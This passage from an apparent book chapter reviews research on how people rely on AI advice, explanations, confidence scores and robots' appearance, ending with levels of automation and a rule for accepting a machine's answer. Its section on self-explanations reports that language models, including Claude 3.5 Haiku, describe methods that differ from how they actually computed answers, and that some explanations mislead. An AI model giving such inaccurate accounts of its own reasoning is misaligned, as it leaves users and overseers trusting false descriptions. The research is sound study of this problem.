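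One of the last apartments had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it $700,000 above an otherwise identical apartment with one bathroom, which is far too much for two extra bathrooms in a one-bedroom home. Anyone who could see the model's weight for bathrooms had the information to catch this mistake.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model understood it, since they were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its ordinary predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature black box. They should have relied on the model more, because people's own adjustments made the estimates worse on average. People who could see the weights also corrected the model's prediction for the three-bathroom apartment less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to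 the American average, had similar results.

The third and fourth experiments narrow this finding. In the third, about 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and seeing its weights then did no harm. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who weren't warned, people who saw the weights again made worse corrections than people who didn't, but the warning essentially eliminated the difference. The researchers suggest that the weights distracted people from the apartment.

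They suggest a second reason for the early results. People with the black box seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed that its prediction would be low, and that guess may have kept their own estimates low too. Like Kempton's valve theorists, they had a false mental model that helped them. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the fourth experiment nobody had to guess the model's prediction, yet showing people the weights still did harm when there was no warning.

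The researchers had themselves used the weights to find apartments that the model would misprice. They were looking for its failures in advance, with no other task at the time, so their work was closer to learning a device model before using a machine than to reading one while making a decision.

### Explanations of single outputs

A neural network has too many weights to display, so researchers have developed methods that explain one output at a time. One well-known method, LIME, makes many small changes to an input and records how the output changes. It then fits a weighted sum that approximates the network's outputs for similar inputs, and shows people the features with the largest weights in that sum. This explanation doesn't trace the network's actual calculations.

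Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether LIME and four other explanation methods help people predict a model's output. They trained 32 undergraduates, who had all taken a course in computer science or statistics, and collected over 2,100 predictions. Some students predicted whether a model would call a film review positive or negative, and others whether a model would put a person's income above $50,000. The students made predictions first without explanations and then with them, on cases that the explanations did not cover.

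Only two of Hase and Bansal's 20 comparisons were clearly positive. LIME raised the share of correct predictions about income by 11 percentage points, from an average of about 71% before explanations. A method that showed the most similar example the model had learned raised accuracy by 10 points when students predicted the effect of changing an input. Chance alone would make about one of the 20 comparisons look significant. The study was also small enough to miss gains of several points, so it shows that these methods were unreliable rather than useless. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped them.

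Being able to predict a model's output is only a step towards using it well. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) measured the decisions people made with an AI's advice. They noted that earlier studies had reported benefits from explanations when the AI was much more accurate than the people. In one of these studies, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and about 75% of the time with an AI's advice and explanations, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have improved their results, whether or not they understood the AI.

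A little algebra shows why. If an AI is right with probability p on a yes-or-no task, then

accuracy = p × (agreement when it is right) + (1 − p) × (1 − agreement when it is wrong)

Suppose an explanation makes a person 10 percentage points more likely to agree with an AI, both when the AI is right and when it is wrong. If the AI is right with probability p, the person's accuracy rises by 10 × (2p − 1) points, which is 8 points if the AI is right 90% of the time and zero if it is right half the time. An experiment shows that explanations calibrate reliance only if it finds that agreement rises when the AI is right and falls when it is wrong.

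Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well: judging whether reviews of beers and of books were positive, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. They recruited 1,626 people and ended up with about 100 for each version of each task. Some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in the reviews or gave a short argument for an answer to the logic question.

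On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlights were right 88% of the time. No kind of explanation significantly improved on showing confidence alone in any of the tasks. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, so these effects roughly cancelled out. On book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy even when the AI was wrong. People could easily spot most of the AI's mistakes on those reviews, which may have taught them to be careful.

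The researchers also tried showing people evidence for two answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with its low-confidence recommendations less often, as intended, but this did not significantly improve their accuracy, which also depended on finding a better answer when they rejected the AI's.

### The feeling of understanding

People may rely on an explained answer because an explanation makes them feel that they understand more than they do. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday objects such as zips, locks and flush toilets, and then to write out step by step how each one works. When people rated their understanding again, the ratings fell. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion was stronger for devices than for facts,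 stories or procedures. One reason they proposed is that people can see many of a device's parts and mistake what they see for what they know.

A highlighted word in a review resembles a visible part. It shows what influenced the output but not how, and a reader can easily guess the rest. This would explain the students' ratings in Hase and Bansal's study, since an explanation can be satisfying without being informative. However, none of these experiments asked people to write out how the AI worked and then rate themselves again, so the illusion is a plausible but unconfirmed cause of their results. The apartment experiments suggest distraction instead, and both could contribute.

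### Explanations from language models

A chatbot that answers a factual question usually adds several sentences of explanation without being asked. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effects of such explanations. They gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions each, with answers from a fictional language model that was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

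The first three columns of figures in the table below come from the experiment. The last column is a calculation of how accurate people would be if the model were right 90% of the time and they agreed with it as often as they did in the experiment.

| What came with the answer | Agreement when the model was right | Agreement when it was wrong | People's accuracy | Accuracy if the model were right 90% of the time |
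|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, which confirms the earlier pattern for language models. Only sources helped people calibrate their reliance. Still, the better choice depends on the model's accuracy. At these rates of agreement, sources alone lead to better decisions than explanations alone until the model is right about 75% of the time. Above that, explanations do better because people need to agree more often. Today's chatbots would be right much more than 50% of the time on most questions. But a person who always agreed with a 90% accurate model would score 90%, so the explanations in this example help mainly by making people less likely to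 doubt right answers.

Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When the answer was right, 71% of people wanted to ask one if it came without an explanation, compared with 28% if it came with one. For wrong answers, the figures were 65% and 28%, which matters because a follow-up question can reveal the mistake.

Some explanations contradicted themselves. One wrong answer claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which is about half. People still agreed with 70% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83% of wrong answers with consistent explanations. The contradictions occurred in only three questions, and Kim and colleagues did not add or remove them deliberately, so something else about those questions may have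 contributed to the difference.

### When a model's account of itself is wrong

The explanations in these answers give reasons why the answer is supposed to be correct, but they don't necessarily describe how the model produced it. In an earlier study, Kim and colleagues interviewed 16 ChatGPT users. Many took such explanations as at least a roughly true description of how the model reached its answer, especially when the explanation laid out a calculation step by step. Three who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected this view.

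A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from how it computed that answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of features inside the network estimated the sum's approximate size, and another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together these produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. It had presumably learned to describe addition from text that people wrote, and learned to add in some other way during training.

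Whether the mismatch between the described method and the network's actual one matters depends on what the user wants to know. The schoolbook method is a good way to check that 36 plus 59 is 95, but it is a bad guide to which sums the model will get wrong, because a person who trusts the description will expect mistakes such as forgetting to carry. Specialists could discover the mismatch only because they had tools for looking inside the network, which users don't have.

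### Whether self-explanations help people predict a model

A false description of a model's mechanism might still help people predict what the model will do. Researchers test whether explanations help with prediction using a method called counterfactual simulation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes the method in two phases. First, a predictor sees a question, the model's answer and a changed version of the question, and guesses how the model will answer the new version. The predictor then guesses again after seeing the model's explanation of its first answer. The explanations are useful if the second guesses are right more often than the first.

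Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this test on 18 language models, with 7,000 pairs of questions. In one task, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease from a short description, and the changed version differed in one or two details, such as age. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

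If a predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the explanations remove 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. Explanations from the 18 models produced gains of 11% to 37%.

*ALMANACS* (2023), an earlier benchmark for explanations, describes an objection. If a model usually gives correct answers, any information about the correct answer will help someone predict the model's answer, even if it comes from a source with no access to the model's internals. Mayne and colleagues partly answer this objection by comparing each model's explanations with ones written by other models that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations were more helpful, even when the other models were more capable, which suggests that they contain some information about the particular model.

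Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, misled every predictor. In one moral dilemma, for example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It chose not to swerve, and its explanation was based on a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, although anyone who believed the explanation would have predicted that it wouldn't.

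A newer paper, *Would this change your answer?* (2026), tested how well five language models of varying ability could predict the behavior of two others. The two models' ordinary self-explanations did not help. After extra training, the explanations became confident and specific but were often wrong, and they helped weak predictors but misled strong ones. The paper suggests that its results may differ from Mayne and colleagues' because the tasks differed. Patient descriptions are more structured than ordinary conversations and list only a few facts, so an explanation that names the decisive fact is very useful when a new case changes it.

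All these predictors were language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) also asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct guesses out of 700. Some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the questions a second time. On the same kind of test, explanations improved a weaker language model's predictions by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. People may therefore gain far less from explanations than the experiments with model predictors suggest.

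The notes people wrote show that they did well when an explanation stated a rule that applied directly to the new question, and badly when it contained a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the new answer. For example, one person read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. GPT-4 is several generations old and the sample was small, so larger experiments with current models could give a different result. Some researchers also doubt the tests themselves. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking a model for an explanation can make its answers worse, so the model being tested may not behave quite like the one people normally use.

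### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

Supporters of explanations can reply that most experiments have used the wrong kind. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain. If reading an explanation takes as much effort as solving the problem, they will skip it and decide without it whether to accept the answer.

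In five studies, 731 people solved mazes in which an AI suggested the exit. Finding the way through a large maze is slow, but an explanation that marks the route is quick to check, because anyone can see whether the route crosses a wall. Explanations reduced people's reliance on wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check. They made little difference on easy mazes, because people could check the answer without help. People also relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more money by being right.

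Suppose a coding assistant is right 90% of the time and each mistake wastes 50 minutes of its user's time. If checking a change always finds the mistake, it saves 5 minutes on average, so a check is worthwhile if it takes one minute but not if it takes 10. A user told only that a file is an unused copy has to search the whole project to check, but if the assistant also lists every place that mentions the file, the user can check by opening two or three of them.

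*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that most explanations of an AI's reasoning don't. This fits much of the evidence. Learning which words in a review swayed an AI doesn't tell a reader whether the review is positive, but a reader can see for themselves when two population figures on the screen contradict each other.

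Kim and colleagues' sources also fit, but only partly. People could use the links to look up the answer, but 189 of the 308 never clicked on any. When the model was wrong, people who clicked got 37% of the answers right, compared with 24% for those who didn't, though more careful people may click more. Most people who clicked still ended with the wrong answer, so the three links were much less helpful than a marked route through a maze.

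The main weakness of verification is that some answers can't be checked in time. A doctor who reads that a patient will probably return to hospital within a month can confirm the facts behind the prediction, but must wait up to a month to learn whether it was right. For such decisions, people need another way to tell when the AI is likely to be wrong.

### Showing confidence and conditions

The most common indication is a confidence score, which did as well as explanations in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. A 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues found that showing confidence helped people calibrate their trust, while explanations had no noticeable effect. Neither improved joint decisions. People can also learn to correct for scores that are consistently too high or too low.

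Even an accurate score may not have the intended effect, because people don't take probabilities at face value. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, draw on prospect theory, an account of how people judge risks, which describes the probability people perceive as

w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.71, their value for Americans, a stated 90% feels like about 79%, and a stated 10% like about 17%. The researchers therefore adjusted an AI's scores so that people would perceive the true probability. They tested this with forecasts of rain and loan repayment. People's decisions moved closer to the predictions when the scores were made accurate and then adjusted, but not when they were only made accurate. People's stated trust didn't change, which is another reason to measure trust and reliance separately.

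The adjustment means showing people a number that the designers know is wrong. It may also stop working if users see enough outcomes to learn what the numbers really mean.

Another approach is to tell people about the situation instead of the AI. In Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh's *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), people decided whether to land a probe on Mars. All of them saw charts of the planned descent. Some had first seen the positions of navigation satellites, the locations of dust storms and the probe's angle of entry into the atmosphere. Everyone recorded a decision, then saw the AI's recommendation and could change their decision. The AI was always right in one study and right 60% of the time in the other, where it failed under a condition the participants had not been told about.

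People who had seen the conditions made better decisions both before and after the AI's advice. They were also better at working out when the AI failed, and their trust matched its reliability more closely, although they had learned nothing about how it worked. Each study had only 90 people in six groups. The people who did worse also had less information about the landing itself, so they would probably have made worse decisions even without the AI. Still, the results agree with the apartment experiments, where people were better at catching the model's mistakes if they had looked at the apartment first or if a warning drew their attention to it.

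A computer could also watch the conditions for the user. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) describes a program that learns from past decisions when to follow an AI's advice or a person's. It uses the facts of each case and everyone's opinions, and needs no access to the AI's internals. The paper measures miscalibrated trust as the difference between the rewards a team earned and the most it could have earned. This standard is harsh because it counts mistakes that nobody could have foreseen as misplaced trust. On data from three earlier studies, following the program would have increased rewards by 10% to 38%. Nobody has yet tried it with people making live decisions, who would also have to decide when to rely on the program.

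## What a robot's body leads people to expect of it

People form beliefs about a robot by looking at it, before it gives any advice or explanation. They infer what it can do from its parts. A face suggests that a robot can speak and understand speech, and hands suggest that it can pick things up.

These inferences are often wrong. Wallkötter, Stower and colleagues (2020), in *A Robot by Any Other Frame*, had people take turns with NAO, a small humanoid robot with a head, arms and hands, to solve a puzzle by moving disks between three poles. The disks were too large for NAO to pick up, so it told its human partner how to make its moves. NAO could compute the shortest solution to the puzzle. A camera in its head filmed the game, but its software only checked three regions of the picture for the disks' colours and couldn't have recognised a cup next to the robot.

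### From one ability to another

Kiesler and Goetz were among the first to study robots through the mental models people form of them, in *Mental models of robotic assistants* (2002). In *The Advisor Robot* (2006), Powers and Kiesler had a humanoid robot give people health advice, and varied its voice and the proportions of its head. A male voice made the robot seem more knowledgeable, and a short chin made it seem more sociable. People who had either impression were more willing to take the robot's advice, although neither feature affects whether the advice is correct.

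People also draw on what they know about other people. Lee, Kiesler and colleagues found that people estimated a robot's factual knowledge from their own knowledge, where the robot came from and the language it spoke. This method works well for guessing what a stranger knows, but where a robot comes from may have no connection with the information its makers gave it.

In *Perceived Robot Capability*, Cha, Dragan and Srinivasa (2015) compared what robots can do with what people think they can do. They distinguished physical abilities, such as doing laundry, from social ones, such as understanding speech. In two studies, one on speed and one on speech, they identified two kinds of mistake: failing to notice a real improvement, and noticing it but also imagining others.

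A robot's speech seems to mislead people about its physical skill. *Singing the Body Electric* (Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2024) cites a finding by Cha and colleagues that people expect a robot that speaks to be better at handling objects. That inference is reasonable about humans, since an adult who speaks fluently can usually carry a cup. But a robot may use separate programs to speak and to control its gripper, so it can be good at one and poor at the other. Kelly and colleagues found a similar habit with trivia questions, where people expected an AI that was better at one subject to be better at others too.

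Kwon, Jung and Knepper (2016) argued in *Human Expectations of Social Robots* that giving a robot better social skills can widen the "expectations gap" between what people expect of it and what it can do, because people generalise from humans and expect the robot to have other human abilities too. *Singing the Body Electric* cites their paper among the evidence that people are less likely to adopt robots that don't meet their expectations.

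### Expectations of 165 robots

Most early studies compared only a few robots, so their results might have depended on those particular robots. Dennler, Ruan and colleagues (2021), in *Using Design Metaphors to Understand User Expectations of Socially Interactive Robot Embodiments*, collected pictures of 165 robots designed to interact with people. They showed each robot from the front and the side, with a silhouette of a person or a hand for scale.

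First, 382 Americans said what each robot looked like. They came up with 199 comparisons, including 38 to robots from popular media such as films and television, like WALL-E. Some people therefore understand real robots partly through fictional ones, which can do whatever the story requires. The researchers used the most common comparisons to sort the robots into three types. In each of two further studies, about 800 people then rated what they expected the robots to be like. The ratings below run from −3 to 3.

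| What people compared the robot to | Number of robots | Expected ability to perceive and interpret its surroundings | Expected competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 46 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| A machine or other object | 91 | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| An animal | 28 | −0.14 | 0.50 |

People expected human-like robots to see, hear and interpret much better than mechanical ones, but they didn't expect them to be more competent overall. They expected more of robots that looked like toddlers than of those that looked like babies, and they expected the most of robots that looked like adults. They also had higher expectations of taller robots' competence, perception and movement.

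When people thought a robot could move around and handle things, they also tended to think it could perceive its surroundings and express itself with gestures. All the correlations between these expectations were above 0.63. Some of these expectations may be sensible, since a robot that moves around a room usually needs sensors to avoid the furniture. Dennler and colleagues measured only what people expected, so their study can't show how often those expectations were wrong. The type of robot explained only about 5% of the variation in ratings of perception and less than 2% of the variation in ratings of competence.

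*Singing the Body Electric* used the same ratings to test how well a computer program could predict people's expectations from a robot's design. The researchers gave the program 59 features of each robot, such as its height and whether it had a mouth. They measured the program's error as the average squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings, and compared it with the error from guessing the average rating for every robot.

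| Expectation | Error from guessing the average | Error using the robot's features | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving and handling objects | 1.42 | 0.38 | 73% |
| Communicating without words | 0.45 | 0.18 | 60% |
| Perceiving and interpreting | 0.28 | 0.19 | 32% |
| Warmth | 0.21 | 0.15 | 30% |
| Competence | 0.18 | 0.13 | 26% |
| Causing discomfort | 0.40 | 0.31 | 23% |

The program was best at predicting expectations about movement and handling objects, probably because these depend on parts people can see, such as arms and wheels. People can't see how well a robot understands speech, so they have to guess from less direct signs. A program that used only the pictures did about as well as one that used the features. The researchers call these results preliminary and point out that videos might create stronger expectations than still pictures.

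### The explanations people expect

A robot's appearance may also affect how people think it makes decisions. Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, showed 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three household robots. In a database that rates robots' human likeness out of 100, Toyota's Human Support Robot, which has an arm with a gripper, scores 10, NAO scores 46, and Nadine, which looks like a woman, scores 97. Each person read descriptions of ten things the robot had done, such as suggesting a nearby café, and wrote the explanation they would expect it to give.

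The researchers counted how many explanations referred to a mental capacity (thinking, perceiving, wanting, feeling or choosing). The share was 64% for Toyota's robot, 72% for NAO and 74% for Nadine. The figure for Toyota's robot is high partly because the definition was broad. For example, "The fridge was empty" counted as a reference to perception because the robot must have noticed it. People hardly ever expected robots to mention feelings or choices, which appeared in six of almost 1,900 coded explanations.

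People who saw Toyota's robot, which had the plainest body, were more likely to expect it to mention sensors or scanning. Its plainness seems to have given them a slightly more accurate idea of how a robot gets its information. People were also less likely to expect the more human-like robots to say that they were following a user's request, so they may not look for the command that caused an unwanted action.

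These effects are small, and the evidence for them is weak. The correlation between human likeness and mental explanations was only 0.18. Kopecka and Such tested many relationships without correcting for the chance that some would look significant by luck. There was only one robot at each level of human likeness, so something else about Toyota's robot or Nadine could also explain the differences.

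### Two characters in one robot

People usually assume that one body means one robot. Moore, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Meet My Sidekick!*, tested whether they could change this assumption with a few words and an extra $10 speaker. They used a wheeled robot called Stretch, which has a camera at the top and a gripper on an arm. They divided 36 people, mostly students, into three groups of 12:

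- In the first group, the robot presented itself as a single character called Ping.
- In the second, two characters called Ping and Pong shared control of the whole robot.
- In the third, Ping controlled the head and wheels, and Pong controlled the arm and gripper. Pong's voice came from a speaker on the robot's wrist.

The division was fictional because the researchers had scripted everything both characters said. But most people in the third group accepted it, and 9 of the 12 placed Ping in the head and Pong in the gripper.

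The robot then made planned mistakes. While sorting blocks, it failed to grasp one and dropped another off the table. Eight of the 12 people in the third group blamed only Pong, while 8 of the 12 in the second group blamed both characters. In another task, the robot swept everyone's blocks off the table. Seven people in the third group blamed only Pong and seven in the second group blamed both, but this time the overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Moore and colleagues think this may be because the robot had to turn its base to sweep the blocks away, which made Ping seem partly responsible.

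Dividing the robot did not clearly change how competent or trustworthy people thought the characters were. The researchers suspected that four people had confused the names, so they swapped those people's answers and analysed the ratings again. In the new analysis, Pong's reliability rating fell from 4.5 to 3.1 out of 7 after the mistakes, while Ping's showed no clear change. This analysis combined the second and third groups, so it doesn't show that giving each character its own part of the body made the difference.

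Moore and colleagues suggest that designers could assign the functions most likely to fail to a separate character, so that people keep trusting the rest of the robot. This would help if the failures had separate causes. Someone whose robot drops a cup has no reason to doubt its weather forecast, and blaming only Pong would limit their distrust to the function that failed, which Lee and See call specificity. But if a faulty battery caused the robot to drop the cup, it could soon affect the wheels too, and a person who blamed only Pong would still trust Ping to drive safely.

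The experiment also produced a small example of the expectations gap. The robot spoke to people in a natural voice, but the researchers had recorded all its lines in advance and it could not hold a conversation. In two sessions, people tried to talk to it and got no reply.

### Following a robot that had got lost

In the experiments so far, people had little to lose by misjudging a robot. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, tested what people would do when they seemed to be in danger. A robot led each of 26 people to a meeting room. With half of them, it first went into the wrong room and circled there. After the participants had settled in, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. The robot then pointed towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door the participants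 had come in through.

All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had just watched it get lost. Smaller follow-up tests used more obvious failures. Even when the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people did not leave the way they had come in.

This is strong evidence that people can rely on a robot after seeing it fail at a similar task, but weaker evidence of why they do so. The robot did not look much like a person, but it had lights, pointing arms and the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. People may have followed it because of the label, or because they assumed the university would not put a useless robot in a burning building. The experiment had no comparison group that received the same directions from a screen or a sign, so it can't show how much the robot's physical presence contributed.

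Earlier work by the same team suggests that the setting matters. In simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. Other studies that *What Am I?* (2024) cites also found that people consider a robot less trustworthy and less reliable if it makes errors while working with them. These findings don't necessarily conflict with the evacuation, because people can rely on a robot they don't fully trust. A person in a smoky corridor may have doubts about a robot and still follow it, especially with only seconds to decide and nobody else offering directions.

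### Meeting a robot in person

If presence can outweigh what people have seen a robot do, it might also outweigh what they have heard about it. The experiments with NAO provide some evidence for this. Wallkötter and colleagues first showed 77 people online a picture of NAO with one of two descriptions. Both gave the same facts, but one presented the robot as having more of a mind, and people who read that one rated its mental capacities higher. In a second online experiment, 62 people watched videos of NAO playing the disk game. They also rated its mental capacities higher when it behaved more socially, with gestures, varied phrases and glances at its partner.

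The researchers then combined the descriptions and behaviours in a third experiment, in which 99 students played the game with a real NAO. Neither had a significant effect. People who had read the generous description gave average ratings of 2.50 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.31 for the rest. The results for behaviour were similar:

| How people saw NAO | Less social behaviour | More social behaviour |
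|---|---|---|
| On video | 1.79 | 2.39 |
| In person | 2.31 | 2.50 |

The difference shrank mainly because people rated the less social NAO higher in person than on video. Perhaps a robot that sits across the table and responds to each move already seems to have some kind of mind, so a few gestures add little. Wallkötter and colleagues suggest more generally that people get more information from a real meeting, so any one influence affects their judgment less.

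They offer this only tentatively, because they thought of it after their predictions had failed. When they tested directly whether the effects were smaller in person, neither result was statistically significant (p = 0.069 for the descriptions and 0.107 for the behaviour). The experiments also differed in other ways. The online participants watched for about five minutes, while the students took part for about 25 and had a puzzle to think about. Of the 232 people who completed the video experiment, 170 failed an attention check, so the remaining 62 may have been unusually careful viewers.

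A robot's physical presence can also affect what people do, as well as how they rate it. In *Comparing a Computer Agent with a Humanoid Robot*, Powers, Kiesler and colleagues (2007) had people interviewed about their health by a character on a screen, a humanoid robot on a screen, or a humanoid robot in the same room. People liked the robot in the room best and spent the most time with it. But they also told it the least about themselves and forgot more of what it said, so their opinions alone would have been a misleading measure of how good an interviewer it was.

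This is a reason to be cautious about the studies of 165 robots and of expected explanations, which used only pictures. Those studies show what people expect when they first see a robot, but these expectations may change once people meet it. The videos that Chen and colleagues used to present language models as companions might also have less influence on someone who has worked with a machine for weeks.

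### What corrects a false belief

A robot's body encourages people to believe that if it has one ability, it also has the others that accompany that ability in a person, and that it perceives what a person in its place would. *Singing the Body Electric* notes that people can keep a false model of a robot even after using it.

Suppose a warehouse worker works alongside a humanoid robot. It turns its head towards her when she speaks, so she assumes that it sees her and will stop if she steps into its path. But the head moves in response to sound, and the robot finds obstacles with a sensor near the floor that can't detect a raised trolley. Months of smooth work won't reveal her mistake if nobody pushes a raised trolley in front of the robot. They may even make her more confident, because each day seems to confirm that the robot notices what is around it.

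She needs to see the robot fail at the particular thing she is wrong about, when this can't hurt anyone. Her employer could have her push an empty trolley into the robot's path during training, while someone stands ready to stop it. In Moore and colleagues' experiment, people lowered their ratings of the robot's reliability after it made mistakes in front of them, from 4.5 to about 3.7 after the sorting task. The evacuation experiment shows why a demonstration may not be enough. People also need an alternative they know and have time to use, such as pressing a stop button they have already practised using.

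The robot could also show her what it has detected, for example by projecting a mark on the floor in front of each obstacle. If no mark appears in front of the trolley, she knows the robot hasn't detected it. Kopecka and Such discuss a similar proposal by Thellman and Ziemke, that robots should tell people what they perceive, and add that robots which look very human could explain themselves in less human terms. The worker would learn more about the risk from "My floor sensor found nothing" than from "I didn't see anything", because she would have reason to wonder what a sensor near the floor might miss.

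## How differences in ability should divide the work

The warehouse worker can see a raised trolley that her robot can't detect, and the robot can carry crates all day without getting tired. An obvious way to divide their work is to give each job to whichever of them does it better. The psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues listed the relative strengths of people and machines in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), a report on how the two could share air traffic control.

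| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint sights and sounds | Responding quickly and applying force smoothly |
| Recognising patterns of light or sound | Repeating routine tasks |
| Improvising | Storing information briefly, then erasing it |
| Remembering a lot for a long time and recalling what matters | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
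| Exercising judgment | |

Fitts's team compared people with the machines of their day, and machines are now better at some of the things the team's list credited to people. Computers, for example, now store and retrieve far more than anyone can remember. A designer can update the list, but it still covers each job separately and leaves out how one job prepares a person for the next. If a machine does all the routine flying and a pilot handles only emergencies, the pilot begins every emergency knowing less about what led up to it.

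### Levels of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, treated automation as a matter of degree. They divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different level on a ten-point scale, which includes these levels:

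- Level 1: the computer gives no help.
- Level 4: it suggests one option.
- Level 5: it carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
- Level 6: it gives the person a limited time to object before it acts.
- Level 7: it acts, then tells the person.
- Level 10: it decides everything and ignores the person.

A hospital could automate the collection of test results almost completely but leave the choice of treatment to a doctor. Parasuraman and colleagues advised designers to consider first how each level of automation would affect people's workload, awareness and skills, and then how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action could do.

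The level also changes what a person needs to know. At level 4 she has to judge whether a suggestion is good. At level 7 the machine has already acted, so she has to know what it did and whether she can undo it.

### Designing around dependence

In *Coactive Design* (2014), Johnson and colleagues objected that levels of automation describe how much a machine does by itself but not what the person and the machine need from each other. They proposed going through a task step by step and asking who can do each step, who could help, and what information or control the helper would need. Help is required when one party can't do the step alone, and optional when it would only make the step faster or more reliable.

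On a scale of automation, the warehouse robot's driving is fully automatic. Johnson and colleagues' method would show that the robot depends on the worker whenever someone has raised a trolley. She can help only if she can see what the robot has detected, predict where it will go next and make it stop. The paper calls these observability, predictability and directability. Making the robot more independent wouldn't remove any of these requirements, and could make its movements harder for her to predict.

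Johnson's team used the method to prepare for a simulated robotics contest and came first. DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the contest in 2013. The win doesn't show how much the method contributed, because the teams also differed in skill and software. In *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 studies of people working with software agents and robots. They criticise most existing frameworks for treating a team as fixed when its roles and goals keep changing.

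When roles are clearly divided, everyone knows what to do, but the division may stop working when conditions change. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that teams need both defined roles and the freedom to exchange them. Exchanging roles requires people to know more, because they can't take over a job without knowing how far it has got.

### When to accept a machine's answer

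In the simplest division of work, a machine answers each case, and a person either accepts the answer or does the task herself. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, derive a rule for this choice. They score a correct result as 1 and a wrong one as −b, and subtract c for the person's time and effort when she does the task herself.

| Choice | Value if the result is right | Value if it is wrong |
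|---|---|---|
| Accept the machine's answer | 1 | −b |
| Do the task oneself | 1 − c | −b − c |

Let p be the chance that the machine is right and a the chance that the person would be right. The rule follows in three steps:

1. Accepting is worth p − (1 − p)b on average, which equals (1 + b)p − b.
2. Doing the task oneself is worth a − (1 − a)b − c, which equals (1 + b)a − b − c.
3. Accepting is at least as good when (1 + b)p − b ≥ (1 + b)a − b − c, which simplifies to p ≥ a − c/(1 + b).

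If a = 0.9, b = 1 and c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.9 − 0.2/2 = 0.8. The person should accept an answer that is 85% likely to be right, even though she would be right 90% of the time, because the extra accuracy isn't worth the effort. If the penalty for a mistake, b, is 9 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 0.88. The rule also gives the 80% threshold in the game with Marvin, the simulated defect detector. In that game a = 1 and, counting 4 cents as one unit, b = 4 and c = 1.

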